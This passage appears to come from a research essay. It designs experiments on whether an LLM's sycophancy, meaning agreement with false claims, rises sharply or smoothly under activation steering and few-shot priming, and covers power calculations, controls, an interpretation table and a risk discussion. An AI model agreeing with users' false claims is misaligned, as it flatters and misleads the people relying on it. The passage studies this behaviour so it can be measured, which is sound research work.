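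A result near 50 percent rules out a single step from 5 to 95 percent in the average rate, but not several smaller steps. A result near 5 or 95 percent shows that most of the change happens in one half of the interval but does not prove a step, so the researchers should test the middle of that half next. A result near 20 or 80 percent fits neither simple prediction and could come from a lopsided smooth curve.

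Halving the interval further makes the test stricter. The table shows the largest difference in agreement between neighboring strengths as the researchers divide the original interval into equal parts.

| Number of parts | Smooth S-curve | Single step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 points | 90 points |
| 2 | 45 points | 90 points |
| 4 | 31 points | 90 points |
| 8 | 18 points | 90 points |
| 16 | 9 points | 90 points |

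Smaller steps require more data. If the researchers use the same claims at every strength, a formula from Miller gives the smallest difference between neighboring strengths that they would detect 80 percent of the time, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm:

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 · √((ω² + 2σ²/K) / n)

n is the number of claims, and K is the number of answers to each claim at each strength. σ² is the average variance of single answers to the same claim, and ω² is the variance between claims in how much the agreement rate changes from one strength to the next. If agreement rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, σ² would be 1/6. With that value, an ω of 0.1 and 400 claims, the smallest detectable difference is about 8 points with one answer per claim at each strength. With five answers, it is about 4 points, or about 5 after correcting for 16 comparisons between neighboring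 strengths. The same noise limits how well the researchers could detect a jump larger than the 9 points that a smooth curve predicts.

Testing 17 strengths this way takes 34,000 answers. The researchers would fit an S-curve and a step function to the results at every second strength, then compare how well each predicts the results at the remaining strengths.

The average can still change gradually when each claim switches sharply. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that the strength at which a word's probability peaks varies between prompts, so different claims may switch at different strengths. At the midpoint, the researchers should sample 20 answers to each of 50 claims. If the model is undecided on every claim, most claims will get between 6 and 14 agreeing answers. If it has switched completely on half of them, the counts will be close to 0 or 20, although the average is the same. The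 one-word test gives each claim's log-odds without sampling noise, so the researchers can plot a separate curve for every claim.

In a standard transformer without separate experts, the curve of log-odds against steering strength cannot contain a discontinuity, apart from tiny rounding steps. Every operation after the steering is continuous, so a small enough change in strength always produces a small change in the log-odds. For such a model, the useful result is how narrow the range of strengths is over which the log-odds shift. In a model that sends each token to a few of many experts, the log-odds can jump, because a slight change in strength may switch which experts process the token.

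As controls, the researchers repeat the sweep with ten random vectors of the same length and with ten vectors built from different halves of the example texts. They also repeat it at a second temperature, with reworded prompts, with another judge, and with stricter and looser rules for what counts as agreement. They then run the whole analysis on simulated answers, some generated from a smooth curve and some from a step, using the same sample sizes. If the analysis cannot distinguish the smooth simulations from the step simulations, it cannot show whether the real model's transition is sharp.

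The intervention is to add earlier exchanges to the prompt, ones in which the assistant agreed with false claims. If the effects of examples and steering add up in log-odds, as Bigelow and colleagues found for personas, the whole curve should shift towards lower steering strengths by a predictable amount. If the change comes from the network breaking down at a certain strength, the examples should barely move the curve.

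| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Gaps shrink with finer spacing and log-odds follow a straight line | A steep change that the S-shaped probability scale explains |
| Log-odds turn sharply at the same strength for most claims, and the step predicts left-out strengths better | An abrupt change in the model, whose cause is worth looking for |
| The average is smooth but single claims switch within a narrow range | Many narrow changes at different strengths |
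| Incoherent answers rise at the same strength, or random vectors have the same effect | Damage to the model, not sycophancy |
| Rates stay near 0 or 100 percent at every strength tested | No verdict until the researchers extend the range |

### A steep change can be dangerous whatever its cause

A claim about risk needs different evidence from a claim about mechanism. Users do not care about log-odds, and if one version of a model complies with 5 percent of harmful requests and the next with 95 percent, the second is far more dangerous, whether or not anything changed abruptly inside it.

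To show that a model poses a risk, researchers need realistic prompts, the temperature users will encounter, a score that measures the practical outcome, and sound error bars. They don't need to show a discontinuity, and results from other seeds matter little if the developer will release only one model. A harmful behavior that increases smoothly can still be a serious risk. At a million requests a day, a harmful answer rate of 0.1 percent means 1,000 harmful answers a day.

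All-or-nothing scores are often the right way to measure risk, as with the multi-step tasks that Windows on Theory describes. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps, and a model's success rate on each rises from 80 to 95 percent. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the attack rises from 11 to 60 percent without any abrupt change in the model.

The mechanism affects how developers can address the risk. If many small improvements multiply, measuring each step can give early warning. If a new internal circuit takes over, earlier success rates may not predict later ones well. Barez and colleagues note that a model's behavior and internals need not change at the same time or equally abruptly, so developers cannot rely on internal measurements alone.

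*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* raises a different objection, that the debate over metrics misses how neural networks work. It argues that abilities come from many simple parts working together and cannot be reduced to the behavior of any one part. That may be true, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular curve jumps, because such a system can change gradually or abruptly.

A safety result can be more worrying if a scoring rule created the jump, because earlier models may have been closer to the dangerous behavior than their scores of zero suggested. Developers should retest those models with a finer measure.
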